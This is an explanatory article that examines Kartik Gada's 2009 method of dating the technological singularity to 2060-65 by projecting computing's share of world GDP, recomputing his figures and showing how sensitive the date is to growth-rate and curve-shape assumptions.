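# Dating the Technological Singularity from Computing's Share of World GDP

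## What does it mean to date the singularity by computing's share of GDP?

The technological singularity is a supposed point after which machine-driven change becomes too fast for humans to foresee or follow. One of the simplest ways to date it uses three inputs. The first is the starting share, an estimate of the percentage of world GDP (gross domestic product, the usual measure of an economy's size) that goes to computing in some recent year. The second is the share growth rate, the yearly percentage by which that share rises, so a move from 1.00 to 1.07 percent of GDP in a year is growth of 7 percent. The third is a threshold, such as 50 percent, chosen to stand for the singularity. The forecaster projects the share forward at the fixed rate, and the year it reaches the threshold is the crossing date. Kartik Gada, who writes the blog The Futurist, used this method in *Timing the Singularity*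 (2009) and arrived at 2060-65, give or take ten years.

### What the date is supposed to mark

The term "singularity" is older than this method of dating it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Irving Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. The economist William Nordhaus recounts both in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017).

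The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the term, has defined it in several ways. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His questions and answers on the book are more exact. There, machines that match human intelligence are only a precursor, and the singularity comes later, when machines redesign themselves so quickly that "unenhanced" human intelligence cannot follow. He set the date at 2045 and kept it in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), where the central event is a merger in which people extend their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud. In this version, the extension lets people keep up with the change, so the singularity is incomprehensible only from our present standpoint.

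Gada defines the singularity more plainly, as the event at which the rate of technological change surpasses humans, much as human civilisation surpassed what other animals could comprehend. The definition does not include a merger with machines or an economic condition. Gada argues that it also rules out describing the world after the singularity, and so asks only when it will happen.

Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a boundary that information technology and artificial intelligence might cross, after which growth rises sharply as improvements spread through the economy. His is the only one of these definitions under which a statistical office could help determine whether a singularity has occurred. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has taken up his definition in *Tracking the economic singularity* and updates twelve indicators of such a transformation every month.

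Either event could happen without the other. If machines did research that no human could follow while the world economy kept growing at 3 percent a year, Gada's singularity would have happened but Nordhaus's would not. Nordhaus's could happen without Gada's if robots whose workings engineers fully understood raised growth to 20 percent a year.

Computing's share of GDP is not part of any of these definitions, but anyone with decent data can calculate it. Nobody could observe the moment when change outruns comprehension, and it is unclear whose comprehension is meant, or of what. A forecast based on the share is also easier to prove wrong than a vaguer one, because it implies a figure for every year along the way, and a reader can compare its figure for 2020 with the actual one.

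Dating the singularity this way requires an extra assumption that the share reaches the threshold at about the time the event occurs. The arithmetic cannot establish this. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as when dividing by zero. Some growth curves have one because they reach infinity at a finite date, but exponential curves do not. Kurzweil acknowledges this about his own forecast and calls the word "singularity" a metaphor. A share that grows by a fixed percentage each year passes 40, 50 and 60 percent without anything special happening to the curve. The choice of 50 percent therefore has to come from an argument about economics or machines, and Gada offers his tentatively, with the word "perhaps".

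### What GDP measures

Much of the trouble with computing's share of GDP comes from the denominator. GDP measures what an economy produces in a year, but adding up every firm's sales would count many things twice. To avoid this, the production-side measure described in *GDP*, an explainer from the UN trade body UNCTAD, sums value added and adjusts for taxes and subsidies on products. A producer's value added is its output minus the inputs it used up from other producers.

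Suppose a chip maker buys no inputs and sells a chip for $100 to a laptop maker, which buys nothing else and sells the finished laptop for $1,000. Their sales total $1,100, but their value added totals $1,000: $100 from the chip maker and $900 from the laptop maker.

Dividing the total revenue of computing firms by GDP overstates computing's share, because a chip sold to a server maker is counted in the revenue of both firms but only once in GDP. The overstatement grows as computing firms sell more to each other. A forecaster can avoid it by adding up either the value added of computing firms or only the final spending on computing products, which means purchases by households, governments and foreign buyers, and investment by firms. The two measures can differ. If a bank buys a server, the purchase is an investment and counts as final spending, but if it rents the same server by the hour,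 the rental is an intermediate input and does not count.

National statisticians collect GDP in current-year prices, which gives nominal GDP. *What Is Gross Domestic Product?* (Callen, 2008), a primer for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explains that comparing output between years requires correcting these figures for inflation. The corrected figure is real GDP. If nominal GDP rises by 6 percent while prices rise by 3 percent, real GDP grows by about 2.9 percent.

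Inflation has little effect on computing's share of GDP if the forecaster treats both figures consistently. Dividing nominal computing spending by the same year's nominal GDP gives a sound percentage, because a general rise in prices raises both figures alike. A forecaster can easily make the mistake of comparing a nominal growth rate for computing with a real one for GDP, because trade figures for chips and computers are usually nominal, while economists usually quote growth in real terms.

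Adjusting computing spending and GDP each for its own prices does not help either, because computing prices fall unusually fast. Nordhaus finds that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014, after allowing for general inflation. At that pace, a fixed budget buys about twice as much computation each year, but the nominal share does not change. The share measures how much people spend on computing, so it is a poor guide to how much computing they get. Kurzweil gives an example, quoted in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. In 1963 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology paid about $3.1 million for an IBM computer, and that sum counted toward GDP. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars.

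Measuring world GDP also requires choosing how to convert every country's output into one currency. One option is market exchange rates, the rates at which currencies trade. The other is purchasing power parity (PPP), the rate at which a sum of money would buy the same goods in both countries. Statistics Canada gives the example of a chair that costs 30 US dollars in the United States and 40 Canadian dollars in Canada, which makes a Canadian dollar worth 75 US cents at PPP. If the market rate were 70 US cents, the Canadian chair would add US$28 to world GDP at market rates and US$30 at PPP.

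The gap is much larger for the world as a whole. Haircuts, rents and other things that do not cross borders are cheap in poorer countries, so converting at PPP makes those countries' economies, and therefore world GDP, look bigger. Chips and servers cross borders and sell at broadly similar prices everywhere, so their total should change far less. Suppose the world spends $2 trillion on computing. That is 2 percent of a world GDP of $100 trillion at market rates, but only 1.25 percent if the same output is valued at $160 trillion at PPP.

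The choice also affects growth rates. According to the IMF (2007), the World Bank used market rates to weight countries when calculating world growth, while the OECD and the IMF used PPP weights, though the IMF also published a market-rate figure. PPP weights count poorer economies more heavily. When those economies are growing faster than rich ones, measured world growth is higher and computing's share appears to rise more slowly. Someone who takes the size of the world economy from one of these bodies and its growth rate from another may unknowingly mix the two systems.

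### Compounding, and why a share grows

A quantity compounds when each year's growth applies to the previous year's growth as well as to the original amount. The handiest summary is the doubling time. For a yearly growth rate g, written as a decimal, it is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer. At 5 percent a year the doubling time is 14.2 years, so a share that starts at 2 percent of GDP reaches 4 percent after 14 years, 8 percent after 28, 16 percent after 43 and 32 percent after 57. The last of those doublings adds 16 points in 14 years, which is more than the 43 years before it added together. This is why extrapolations of this kind look harmless for decades and then dramatic.

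Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday. When he returns a few weeks later, they cover the whole lake and his fish are dead. Seven doublings were enough, because they multiplied the pads by 128.

The parable is like a computing-share forecast, with a starting share under 1 percent and a threshold of 100 percent. The important difference is that the lake stays the same size while the world economy grows, so computing can double while its share of the economy stays the same. The share rises only when computing grows faster than the economy as a whole.

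The exact rule follows from the definition. Call computing spending C and GDP Y, so that the share is C/Y. A year later the share is C × (1 + computing growth) divided by Y × (1 + GDP growth), and dividing the new share by the old one makes C and Y cancel. What remains is

share growth = (1 + computing growth) / (1 + GDP growth) − 1

If computing spending grows by 10 percent a year and GDP by 6 percent, both in nominal terms, computing's share of GDP grows by 1.10/1.06 − 1, or 3.8 percent a year. Computing spending doubles in a little over seven years, but its share of GDP takes almost 19 years to double.

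Subtracting one rate from the other gives 4 percent, slightly above the exact rate. Over fifty years, the share would grow 7.1-fold at 4 percent and 6.4-fold at the exact rate. Mixing nominal and real growth rates causes a much larger error. With the same 10 percent for computing and the real GDP growth of 2.9 percent from the earlier example, the formula returns 6.9 percent, and the share appears to double in about ten years instead of 19.

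Computing is itself part of GDP, so its share becomes harder to raise as it gets larger. When the share is 1 percent, this effect is small. If computing grows by 10 percent a year and everything else by 6 percent, GDP grows by 6.04 percent and the share by 3.7 percent. When computing is half of the economy, the same growth rates raise GDP by 8 percent and the share by only 1.9 percent. Computing would have to grow by about 14 percent a year to keep the share growing at 3.7 percent. A forecaster who holds the share's growth rate fixed all the way to 50 percent is therefore assuming, perhaps unintentionally, that computing accelerates relative to the rest of the economy as it gets larger. That assumption must eventually fail, because one more doubling from 50 percent would make computing the entire economy.

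### Two methods that resemble it

Kurzweil bases his date on computer power per dollar. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, starts from the capacity of all living human brains, about 10²⁶ computations per second. In this reconstruction, the computing capacity produced in a single year would be a billion times greater than that by the mid-2040s. The calculation includes spending but depends mostly on the falling price of computation, so Kurzweil could get a date even if computing's share of GDP never rose again, whereas Gada could not. Kurzweil's threshold is no easier to defend than Gada's, though. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the multiple should be a billion, when machines would already match all human brains in the early 2030s.

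Other forecasters extrapolate total GDP and ignore what it consists of. McDonald, in the blog essay *The scary, scary singularity*, notes that the world economy took about 210 years to double after 1600, while the doubling that ended in the mid-1960s took only about 15. Unlike growth at a fixed rate, growth whose doubling times keep shrinking like that can reach infinity at a finite date. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also uses gross world product and asks whether it could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. Such growth could in principle begin while computing was still a small part of the economy.

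## How was the 2060-65 date calculated?

In *Timing the Singularity*, Gada combined four estimates of the date into one range. He took three from other sources, one of them a Star Trek film. The fourth is his own projection of computing's share of world GDP, and it is the only one a reader can recalculate from its inputs.

### The products Gada counted

Gada counted spending on products that improve by an average of 59 percent a year per dollar, rather than using a statistical office's definition of the computer industry. The 59 percent comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gada takes computing power per dollar to double every 18 months, which is a factor of 2^(12/18), or 1.59, a year. He included chips, storage, software, biotechnology and "a few other industries". He put the total at about $700 billion a year as of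 2008, which he gave as 1.5 percent of world GDP.

Gada calls the effect of these products on the economy the "Impact of Computing", a term from an earlier blog post in which he tried to measure how quickly computing was spreading. He estimated that the computing and storage industries had grown by about 15 percent a year for fifty years, with annual growth ranging from −12 to +30 percent, and assumed a slower 12 percent for the next couple of decades. If spending on computing rises 12 percent a year, and each dollar buys 59 percent more computing than the year before, the amount bought grows by a factor of 1.59 × 1.12 = 1.78, or 78 percent a year. Gada admitted that this was a very imperfect measure.

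Gada's example was the iPod. A $399 iPod held 5 gigabytes in 2001 and 60 gigabytes in 2005, twelve times as much. Apple sold about 381,000 iPods in 2002 and 22.5 million in 2005, 59 times as many. Gada multiplied 12 by 59 and got 708 times the impact. The two periods do not quite match (four years for the storage, three for the sales), and one hit product is poor evidence about an industry. But the example shows that the 78 percent refers to a quantity of computing, such as gigabytes, and not a sum of money.

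Computing's share of GDP is a ratio between two sums of money, so the 78 percent growth rate doesn't apply to it. If Gada had applied that rate to computing's 1.5 percent share in 2009, computing would have passed half of the world economy in 2015. He projected only the money, so the 59 percent rate of chip improvement determines which products belong in the $700 billion but doesn't affect his date. If chips had improved half as fast while people spent just as much on them, every year in his table would be the same.

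### From the inputs to a year

Gada estimated the growth rate of computing's share by comparing the semiconductor industry, which was growing by 12 to 14 percent a year, with world GDP, which was growing by 6 to 7 percent, both in nominal terms. This gave him rates of 6, 7 or 8 percent a year. He combined each rate with a starting share of 1, 1.5 or 2 percent, and set the threshold at 50 percent because he expected the other half of the economy to shrink quickly from then on.

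The crossing date follows from the rule for compound growth. A share that starts at s and grows at a yearly rate g reaches s × (1 + g)ⁿ after n years. Setting this equal to the threshold, dividing both sides by s and taking logarithms gives

years to the threshold = ln(threshold / starting share) / ln(1 + share growth rate)

If the share starts at 1 percent and grows 8 percent a year, it must become 50 times larger to reach 50 percent. Dividing the logarithm of 50 (3.912) by the logarithm of 1.08 (0.0770) gives 50.8 years. Counting from 2009 gives 2059, the year Gada states for these assumptions.

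He states the value of only one cell of his table in words. The table below gives recalculated values for all nine cells, counting from 2009 and dropping fractions of a year, and the value for that cell matches his.

| Share growth rate | Starting share 1% | Starting share 1.5% | Starting share 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% a year | 2076 | 2069 | 2064 |
| 7% a year | 2066 | 2060 | 2056 |
| 8% a year | 2059 | 2054 | 2050 |

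Some of Gada's cells may differ from these by a year. Counting from 2008, the year of his $700 billion figure, and rounding to the nearest year also gives 2059 for the cell he states, but changes the 6 percent row to 2075, 2068 and 2063. With either method, 2060 is both the middle cell and the median of the nine. Gada says even a substantial downward revision moves the date only by years, but the corners of the table are about a quarter of a century apart.

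### Do the inputs hold up?

World GDP in 2008 was a little over $60 trillion at market exchange rates, so $700 billion was about 1.1 percent of it. The 1.5 percent figure implies a world GDP of about $47 trillion, which was close to the actual level in the middle of that decade, so Gada may have divided by an old figure. Converting at purchasing power parity would lower the percentage further.

This error has little effect on the date. A share that starts at 1.1 percent and grows 7 percent a year reaches the threshold in 2065, five years later than one that starts at 1.5 percent but still within the range he announced. He had also allowed for a starting share as low as 1 percent.

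The growth rates are a bigger problem. Gada does not show how he got 6, 7 and 8 percent from his two trends, but subtracting 6 from 12 and from 14 gives the ends of that range. The exact method is to divide one growth factor by the other. The share then grows by 4.7 percent (1.12/1.07 − 1) if semiconductors grow by 12 percent and GDP by 7 percent, and by 7.5 percent (1.14/1.06 − 1) if they grow by 14 and 6 percent.

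Gada's own industry figures therefore imply 4.7 to 7.5 percent, and the midpoints of his two trends imply 6.1 percent. His use of subtraction explains only part of the discrepancy. Even by subtraction, 12 percent for chips and 7 percent for GDP would have given 5 percent, a case he left out. No combination of his figures gives the 8 percent he used in another row.

With a starting share of 1.5 percent, Gada's rates give crossing dates from 2054 to 2069, and the corrected rates give 2057 to 2085. At the midpoints of the rates, the date moves from 2060 to 2068. Unlike correcting the mistake about world GDP, correcting the rates moves part of the forecast outside his stated limits, since 2085 is ten years past the last year he considers possible.

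Gada did correctly use nominal growth for both semiconductors and GDP. If he had used real GDP growth of 3 or 4 percent, the share would have appeared to grow by 8 to 11 percent a year, and his dates would have been far too early.

A harder problem is that the growth rate and the starting share describe different things. The 12 to 14 percent is the growth rate of the semiconductor industry, but the $700 billion also includes software, storage and biotechnology, and Gada gives no growth rate for the whole group. Chip sales can easily grow faster than the rest. If a car maker puts twice as many chips into each car, chip sales double while car sales stay the same. Gada also does not say whether the $700 billion is sales or value added. If it is sales, it counts some chips twice.

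### The other dates

Gada calls his methods "independent", and much of his post's persuasiveness comes from their agreement. If four unrelated approaches all pointed to the early 2060s, that would be stronger evidence than a single table of round numbers.

One date is Kurzweil's 2005 forecast that the singularity will occur in 2045. Gada thinks Kurzweil usually gets the nature of a development right but overestimates the rate of progress by 50 percent, partly because Kurzweil claims that computer power per dollar doubles every year, while Gada puts it at 18 months. He therefore stretches Kurzweil's 40 years to 60, which gives 2065. Gada also suspects some wishful thinking, because Kurzweil would turn 97 in 2045 and Gada thinks people who look forward to the singularity tend to place it within their own expected lifetimes.

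Stretching the wait by half would be correct if Kurzweil's forecast were just the number of doublings multiplied by the time each one takes. AI Impacts describes it as largely a hardware extrapolation combined with a guess, and there is no reason for the guess to stretch by the same factor. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay in the newsletter Letters from Prometheus, argues that Kurzweil's predictions become less accurate the further ahead he looks, because few trends keep the same intensity for twenty years. If so, a 50 percent correction that works for his ten-year forecasts will probably not work for a forty-year one.

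Another date comes from John Smart, a systems theorist who founded the website SingularityWatch.com in 1999, according to Edge's profile *John Smart*. Gada reports that in 2003 Smart predicted the singularity for 2060, give or take 20 years. The range of 2040 to 2080 includes every date in Gada's table, but it also includes Kurzweil's 2045, which Gada rejects, so Smart's prediction is no reason to prefer Gada's date to Kurzweil's.

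The last borrowed date is 2063, from the film *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996). Humans meet extraterrestrials that year, and in the world of the series their progress then speeds up greatly. Gada credits the franchise with impressive accuracy in its earlier predictions. He calls this one only "interesting to note", but still includes it among the points he combines. The date is not evidence about computing, because it comes from a fictional plot in which a visit from aliens causes the acceleration.

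Estimates support each other when they could go wrong for different reasons, but Kurzweil's date and Gada's table would both fail if computing stopped advancing or spreading at its late-twentieth-century pace. The two men's ideas also overlap. In *The Exponential Trendline of Economic Growth*, the opening chapter of a later book, Gada recommends a 2001 essay by Kurzweil as one of the best places to read about accelerating change. Kurzweil's original date of 2045 falls outside the range Gada settled on, and the two dates agree only because Gada moved it by twenty years, using his own figure for the doubling time.

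Gada also chose which forecasts to include, and others were available in 2009. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 2000 analysis in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued, partly from hardware trends, that people should take seriously the prospect of human-level AI before 2050. That is weaker than a prediction, and human-level AI is a different event from the singularity. Still, a forecaster who gave such work as much weight as Star Trek might well have reached an earlier date.

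Retellings can also easily leave out the adjustment to Kurzweil's date. *Predicting the Singularity* (2015), a post on a Vanderbilt University blog, repeats Gada's range of 2060-65 and lists Kurzweil among the people who think the same.

### The prediction wall

Gada had another reason, not used in the table, for expecting a date around then. In three and a half years of blogging, he had noticed a "prediction wall" at about 2040, beyond which he found it very hard to say anything specific about technology. By contrast, he thinks a forecaster in 1900 could have described the technology of 1940 without much trouble, because new inventions took well over thirty years to reach most people. He suggests that the last couple of decades before the singularity may also lie beyond the wall, which would put the singularity at about 2060.

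A wall of this kind may move with the observer. If people can foresee technology about thirty years ahead, someone writing in 2009 will find a wall near 2040, and someone writing in 2040 will find one near 2070. Gada's argument works only if the wall stays at the same date, and by 2009 he had watched it for less than four years. He says that many other leading futurists had noticed the same thing, but if they could also see about thirty years ahead, they would have noticed it whether or not a singularity was coming.

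### How the range came together

The four dates are 2065 from Kurzweil after the adjustment, 2060 from Smart, 2063 from Star Trek and 2060 from the middle of the table. They span 2060 to 2065, exactly the range Gada announces. He gives no rule for combining them and does not show how he derived the margin of ten years on either side, which widens the range to 2050-75. Those limits are close to the earliest and latest dates in the table. Gada writes as if the calculation explained why his blog's address, singularity2050.com, contains the year 2050, although the blog was already more than three years old.

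Gada then claims that there is "virtually no statistical probability" of a singularity outside 2050-75. His method does not produce probabilities, because the table combines three guesses about one number with three guesses about another, and he does not say how likely he thinks each guess is. If all nine cells of the recomputed table were equally likely, the chance of a crossing date in 2060-65 would be two in nine. Four cells give dates before 2060 and three give dates after 2065, including 2076, a year outside his range.

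### The ATOM book

Gada does not seem to have published a revised date, but he kept using the share. It is central to his book *The Accelerating TechnOnomic Medium ('ATOM')*, which he first put online as an e-book. In it, he argues that falling technology prices pull down the general price level, and that central banks should respond by creating ever more money, which can pay for government spending.

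According to Greenhall's summary of this argument in *An exciting new idea in Basic Income* (2016), rapidly deflating technologies made up about 0.5 percent of world GDP in 1992, 1 percent in 2004 and 2 percent in 2016. The share doubles exactly every twelve years, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a set of measurements. This is growth of 5.9 percent a year, slightly below the slowest rate in the 2009 table. It also implies a share of about 1.3 percent in 2008, lower than the 1.5 percent Gada had given.

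If these technologies are the same products he counted in 2009, the old formula applies to the newer figures. A share of 2 percent in 2016, growing by 5.9 percent a year, reaches 50 percent in 2071, six years after the 2060-65 range ends but still within the outer limits.

Gada's own threshold in the book is far lower than 50 percent. In the chapter *Implementation of the ATOM Age for Nations*, he writes that a country can begin to fund its government with new money once technological products make up approximately 2 percent of its GDP, a level the United States had recently reached. This is hard to reconcile with a figure of 2 percent for the whole world in 2016, because he counts the United States among the most technology-dense countries and its share should be well above the average. He may have used a narrower definition for the national figure, or both numbers may be rough.

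The publisher's abstract goes further and describes technology as "just years" from being the dominant force across the entire economy. Growing at 5.9 percent a year, a share of 2 percent would still be under 4 percent a decade later. So the dominance Gada means in the book must work through prices rather than the technology sector's size. If technology can dominate an economy at 3 or 4 percent of GDP, it is less clear what more would change at 50 percent.

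Gada has revised some of his predictions for nearer dates. In the abstract of the first edition, he wrote that most taxes could disappear by 2025 and that governments that ignored his advice would cause a major financial crisis as early as 2017. In the abstract of the second edition, Gada (2020) changed the date for the end of most taxes to 2025-30 and removed the warning about 2017.

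## How far does the date move when the assumptions change?

The corners of Gada's table in *Timing the Singularity* contradict his claim that a substantial downward revision moves the date only by years. The claim is roughly right for the starting share but badly wrong for the growth rate, and the table shows little of this error because it stops at 6 percent.

### One input at a time

Take the middle cell of the table as the base case. Its starting share of 1.5 percent, share growth of 7 percent a year and threshold of 50 percent give a wait of 51.8 years and a date of 2060. If the starting share is half as large, it has to double once more, which takes 10.2 years at this rate and moves the date to 2071. Halving the threshold removes a doubling and moves the date to 2050. Even if the true starting share were a tenth of Gada's figure, the date would move back by only 34 years.

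Changing the growth rate has a much larger effect. This table keeps the other two inputs at their base values:

| Share growth rate | Years to 50 percent | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 8% a year | 45.6 | 2054 |
| 7% a year | 51.8 | 2060 |
| 6% a year | 60.2 | 2069 |
| 5% a year | 71.9 | 2080 |
| 4% a year | 89.4 | 2098 |
| 3% a year | 119 | 2127 |
| 2% a year | 177 | 2186 |
| 1% a year | 352 | 2361 |

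If computing outgrows the economy by 3 percent a year, the date falls in the next century, and at 1 percent the wait is three and a half centuries.

The date is more sensitive to the growth rate than to the starting share because of how each enters the formula. The starting share enters through a logarithm, so doubling or halving it changes the wait by a fixed number of years. The growth rate is in the denominator as ln(1 + g), which is close to g for small rates, so the wait is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate, and halving the rate roughly doubles the wait. Lowering the starting share by a tenth, from 1.5 to 1.35 percent, adds 1.6 years, while lowering the growth rate by a tenth, from 7 to 6.3 percent, adds 5.6 years.

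Slower share growth delays the date by more than equally faster growth advances it. If share growth is 9 percent instead of 7, the date comes 11 years earlier, but if it is 5 percent, the date comes 20 years later. The forecast's margin of error should therefore be longer on the late side.

### A small gap between two large rates

Share growth is especially easy to get wrong because it is roughly the difference between two large growth rates. If world GDP grows by 6.5 percent a year, the middle of Gada's range, the 15 percent a year he estimated for computing's past growth gives share growth of 8.0 percent and a date of 2054. The 12 percent he assumed for the coming decades gives 5.2 percent and 2078, so his own downward revision delays the date by 24 years. If computing slowed further, to 10 percent a year, its share would grow by 3.3 percent and the date would be 2117.

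Weaker GDP growth, by contrast, makes the date earlier. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, an analysis of long-term projections by professional forecasters, reports that in 2010 they expected the world economy to grow by 3.3 percent in 2020, and that by 2018 their long-term forecast had fallen to 2.5 percent. Taking the same 0.8 percentage points off GDP growth in the base case, without changing computing's growth, moves the singularity from 2060 to 2055. But firms with disappointing sales would probably also buy fewer computers, so a forecaster shouldn't change one growth rate and assume that the other stays the same.

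The share can also fall. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, a post in an investment newsletter, the share of national income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0 percent. This measure differs from Gada's, and a newsletter is a weak source for it. But extrapolating from the late 1990s would have given a crossing date, while extrapolating from the years after 2000 would have given none, because the share was falling.

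### What happens to the rest of the economy

Assuming that computing's share of GDP grows at a fixed rate also implies a forecast for the rest of the economy. In the base case, this assumption must fail by 2071, when computing would make up the whole economy, but problems arise before 2060.

Call GDP Y and computing's share s, so that the rest of the economy is (1 − s) × Y. If GDP grows by 6.5 percent and the share by 7 percent, the rest is worth (1 − 1.07s) × 1.065Y a year later. It shrinks in money terms when

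1.065 × (1 − 1.07s) < 1 − s

which rearranges to s > 0.065/0.1396, or about 47 percent. The base case reaches that point roughly a year before the crossing date. By then the rest of the economy has slowed from growth of 6.4 percent a year in 2009 to none at all.

These figures are nominal, so part of the growth is inflation. If prices outside computing rise by 3 percent a year, real output there starts to fall once computing's share reaches 32 percent, in 2054. For several years before the singularity, people's total purchases of everything else would shrink each year.

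Software could take over activities that now belong to the rest of the economy, so that a taxi fare, for example, became a payment for computing. Gada seems to have something like this in mind when he writes of human-surpassing artificial intelligence within the other half of the economy. But then the forecast depends on a large transfer of activities from the rest of the economy to computing, and we can't infer the speed of that transfer from fifty years of rising chip sales.

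### The S-curve version

A milder assumption is that computing and the rest of the economy each grow at their own constant rate. In that case the share itself no longer compounds. What compounds is the ratio of computing to everything else, s/(1 − s), and the formula becomes

years to 50 percent = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln(1 + growth rate of the ratio)

With a starting share of 1.5 percent, the ratio of computing to the rest of world GDP is 1.5 to 98.5. This ratio must grow 65.7-fold to reach 1, while the share in Gada's version must grow only 33.3-fold. If the ratio grows by 7 percent a year, it reaches 1 in 61.8 years, ten more than in the base case. With this constant growth in the ratio, the share follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at 50 percent and flattens as it approaches 100 percent.

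| Year | Share growing by 7% a year | Ratio growing by 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 2029 | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| 2039 | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| 2049 | 22.5% | 18.6% |
| 2059 | 44.2% | 31.0% |
| 2069 | 86.9% | 46.9% |

For the first twenty years, the two columns are so close that ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. A forecaster can't use data from this period to choose between the curves, even though the choice moves the projected date by a decade.

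The S-curve has a better record than the fixed rate. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, used it to describe how a new technology displaces an old one, and found that it fitted data on a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well. Many later studies describe substitution the same way, according to *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013). Fisher and Pry's model assumes that once a new technology has taken a few percent of a market, it goes on to take the rest. This assumption is reasonable for synthetic fibre replacing natural fibre, since both are used to make the same products, such as shirts. It is harder to apply to computing and the whole of GDP, because GDP includes goods, such as food, that computers don't replace.

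Even this version requires rapid growth in the world economy. Computing would grow by 13.8 percent a year and everything else by 6.4 percent. As computing's share rose, nominal world growth would increase from 6.5 percent in 2009 to about 10 percent when computing reached half of GDP. The second half of the transition would also be slower than Gada expected. On the S-curve, the rest of the economy would take another 32 years to fall from half of GDP to a tenth.

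The curve may also level off below 100 percent. Suppose people always spend at least 40 percent of their money on things outside computing, so computing's share has a ceiling of 60 percent. If the ratio of the share to the gap between the share and the ceiling grows by 7 percent a year, computing reaches 50 percent after 78 years, in 2086. With a ceiling of 55 percent, it reaches 50 percent in 2095, and with a ceiling below 50 percent, it never does.

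Nobody could have estimated the ceiling from data on the first 1.5 percent. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, reports the view that no estimate of a final level is trustworthy before the curve's midpoint, which here is the event Gada wants to date. According to the review, fitting procedures are also biased, producing curves that flatten as early and as low as the procedure allows. A forecaster who fitted the ceiling by computer would probably set it too low, and might conclude that computing had nearly finished growing.

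More careful fitting may not help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out that the first people to adopt a technology may differ from later adopters. If they do, the early data contain no information about where the curve bends or stops, and fitting a logistic curve to them produces "spurious certainty". Something similar could be true of computing if the first activities to use it, such as accounting and telephone switching, were unusually easy to computerise.

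### Starting share and growth rate depend on the same definition

Gada varies the starting share and the growth rate separately in his nine-cell table, although both depend on what counts as computing. Chips alone make up a small share that can grow quickly. Adding software, storage and biotechnology gives a larger share that probably grows more slowly. If so, the sensible combinations are a 1 percent share with 8 percent growth, 1.5 percent with 7 percent, and 2 percent with 6 percent. These give 2059, 2060 and 2064, a spread of five years. The table's earliest and latest dates, 2050 and 2076, come from pairing a large share with fast growth and a small share with slow growth, respectively, so on this point Gada could have defended a narrower range.

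He mixed the broad definition with the narrow one, and the size of the resulting error depends on how much of the basket is chips. Suppose chips are 0.4 percent of world GDP and grow by 7 percent a year relative to it, while the other 1.1 percent only keeps pace with GDP. The whole basket then reaches half of GDP after 71 years, in 2080, when almost all of it is chips.

Measuring the growth of the whole basket wouldn't have solved the problem. In this example, the basket's share grows by only 1.9 percent in the first year, because most of the basket isn't growing faster than GDP. Extrapolating that rate gives a wait of 190 years. But the share's growth speeds up towards 7 percent as chips become a larger part of the basket, and a fixed rate doesn't account for this. Projecting each component separately does, but it requires a growth rate for each one.

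### How wide should the range be?

Gada treats a date outside 2050-75 as practically impossible. Even if his starting share and threshold are exactly right, computing's share of world GDP must grow by an average of between about 5.5 and 8.9 percent a year for the date to fall within those limits. If GDP grows by 6.5 percent a year, computing must grow by at least 12.3 percent a year until 2075. Gada's lower figure for the semiconductor industry is 12 percent, slightly below that minimum.

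Research on long-range forecasts gives little reason for such confidence. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) tested whether countries that grow fast keep doing so. In samples of up to 142 countries, the correlation between growth in one decade and the next was between 0.24 and 0.36. Between two twenty-year periods separated by another twenty years, it was 0.05. Pritchett and Summers blame many of the great forecasting errors of the past half century on treating a recent growth rate as permanent. They give the example of Paul Samuelson, who wrote in the 1961 edition of his textbook that the Soviet economy had a substantial chance of overtaking the American one by the 1980s.

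Evidence from countries may not apply to computing, which has grown far more consistently than most of them if Gada is right about its fifty years of growth at 15 percent. Evidence about individual technologies also supports him more. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) took cost records for 53 technologies and extrapolated each trend from various past dates, using only the data available by then. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make the forecasts useless. However, they tested forecasts only up to twenty years ahead, and they forecast what technologies cost, which is more predictable than what people spend on them.

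Farmer and Lafond also derive how the error should grow. With a long record to learn from, the typical squared error of a forecast is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K measures how much growth varies from year to year, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years in the record. The first term comes from shocks that pile up along the way. The second comes from not knowing the true growth rate, and since it rises with the square of τ, it eventually dominates. With fifty years of data and a forecast fifty years ahead, the two are equal. A forecaster who allows for shocks but treats the estimated growth rate as exact has left out half of the squared error.

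Gada's range of −12 to +30 percent for annual growth in computing and storage over fifty years gives a rough estimate of K. The highest and lowest of fifty draws from a bell curve are usually about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which makes K about 9 percent. With this value and the base case as the central forecast, the formula gives roughly two chances in three that the crossing date falls between 2049 and 2077. The 95 percent range is 2041 to 2105, which extends much further after the central forecast than before it.

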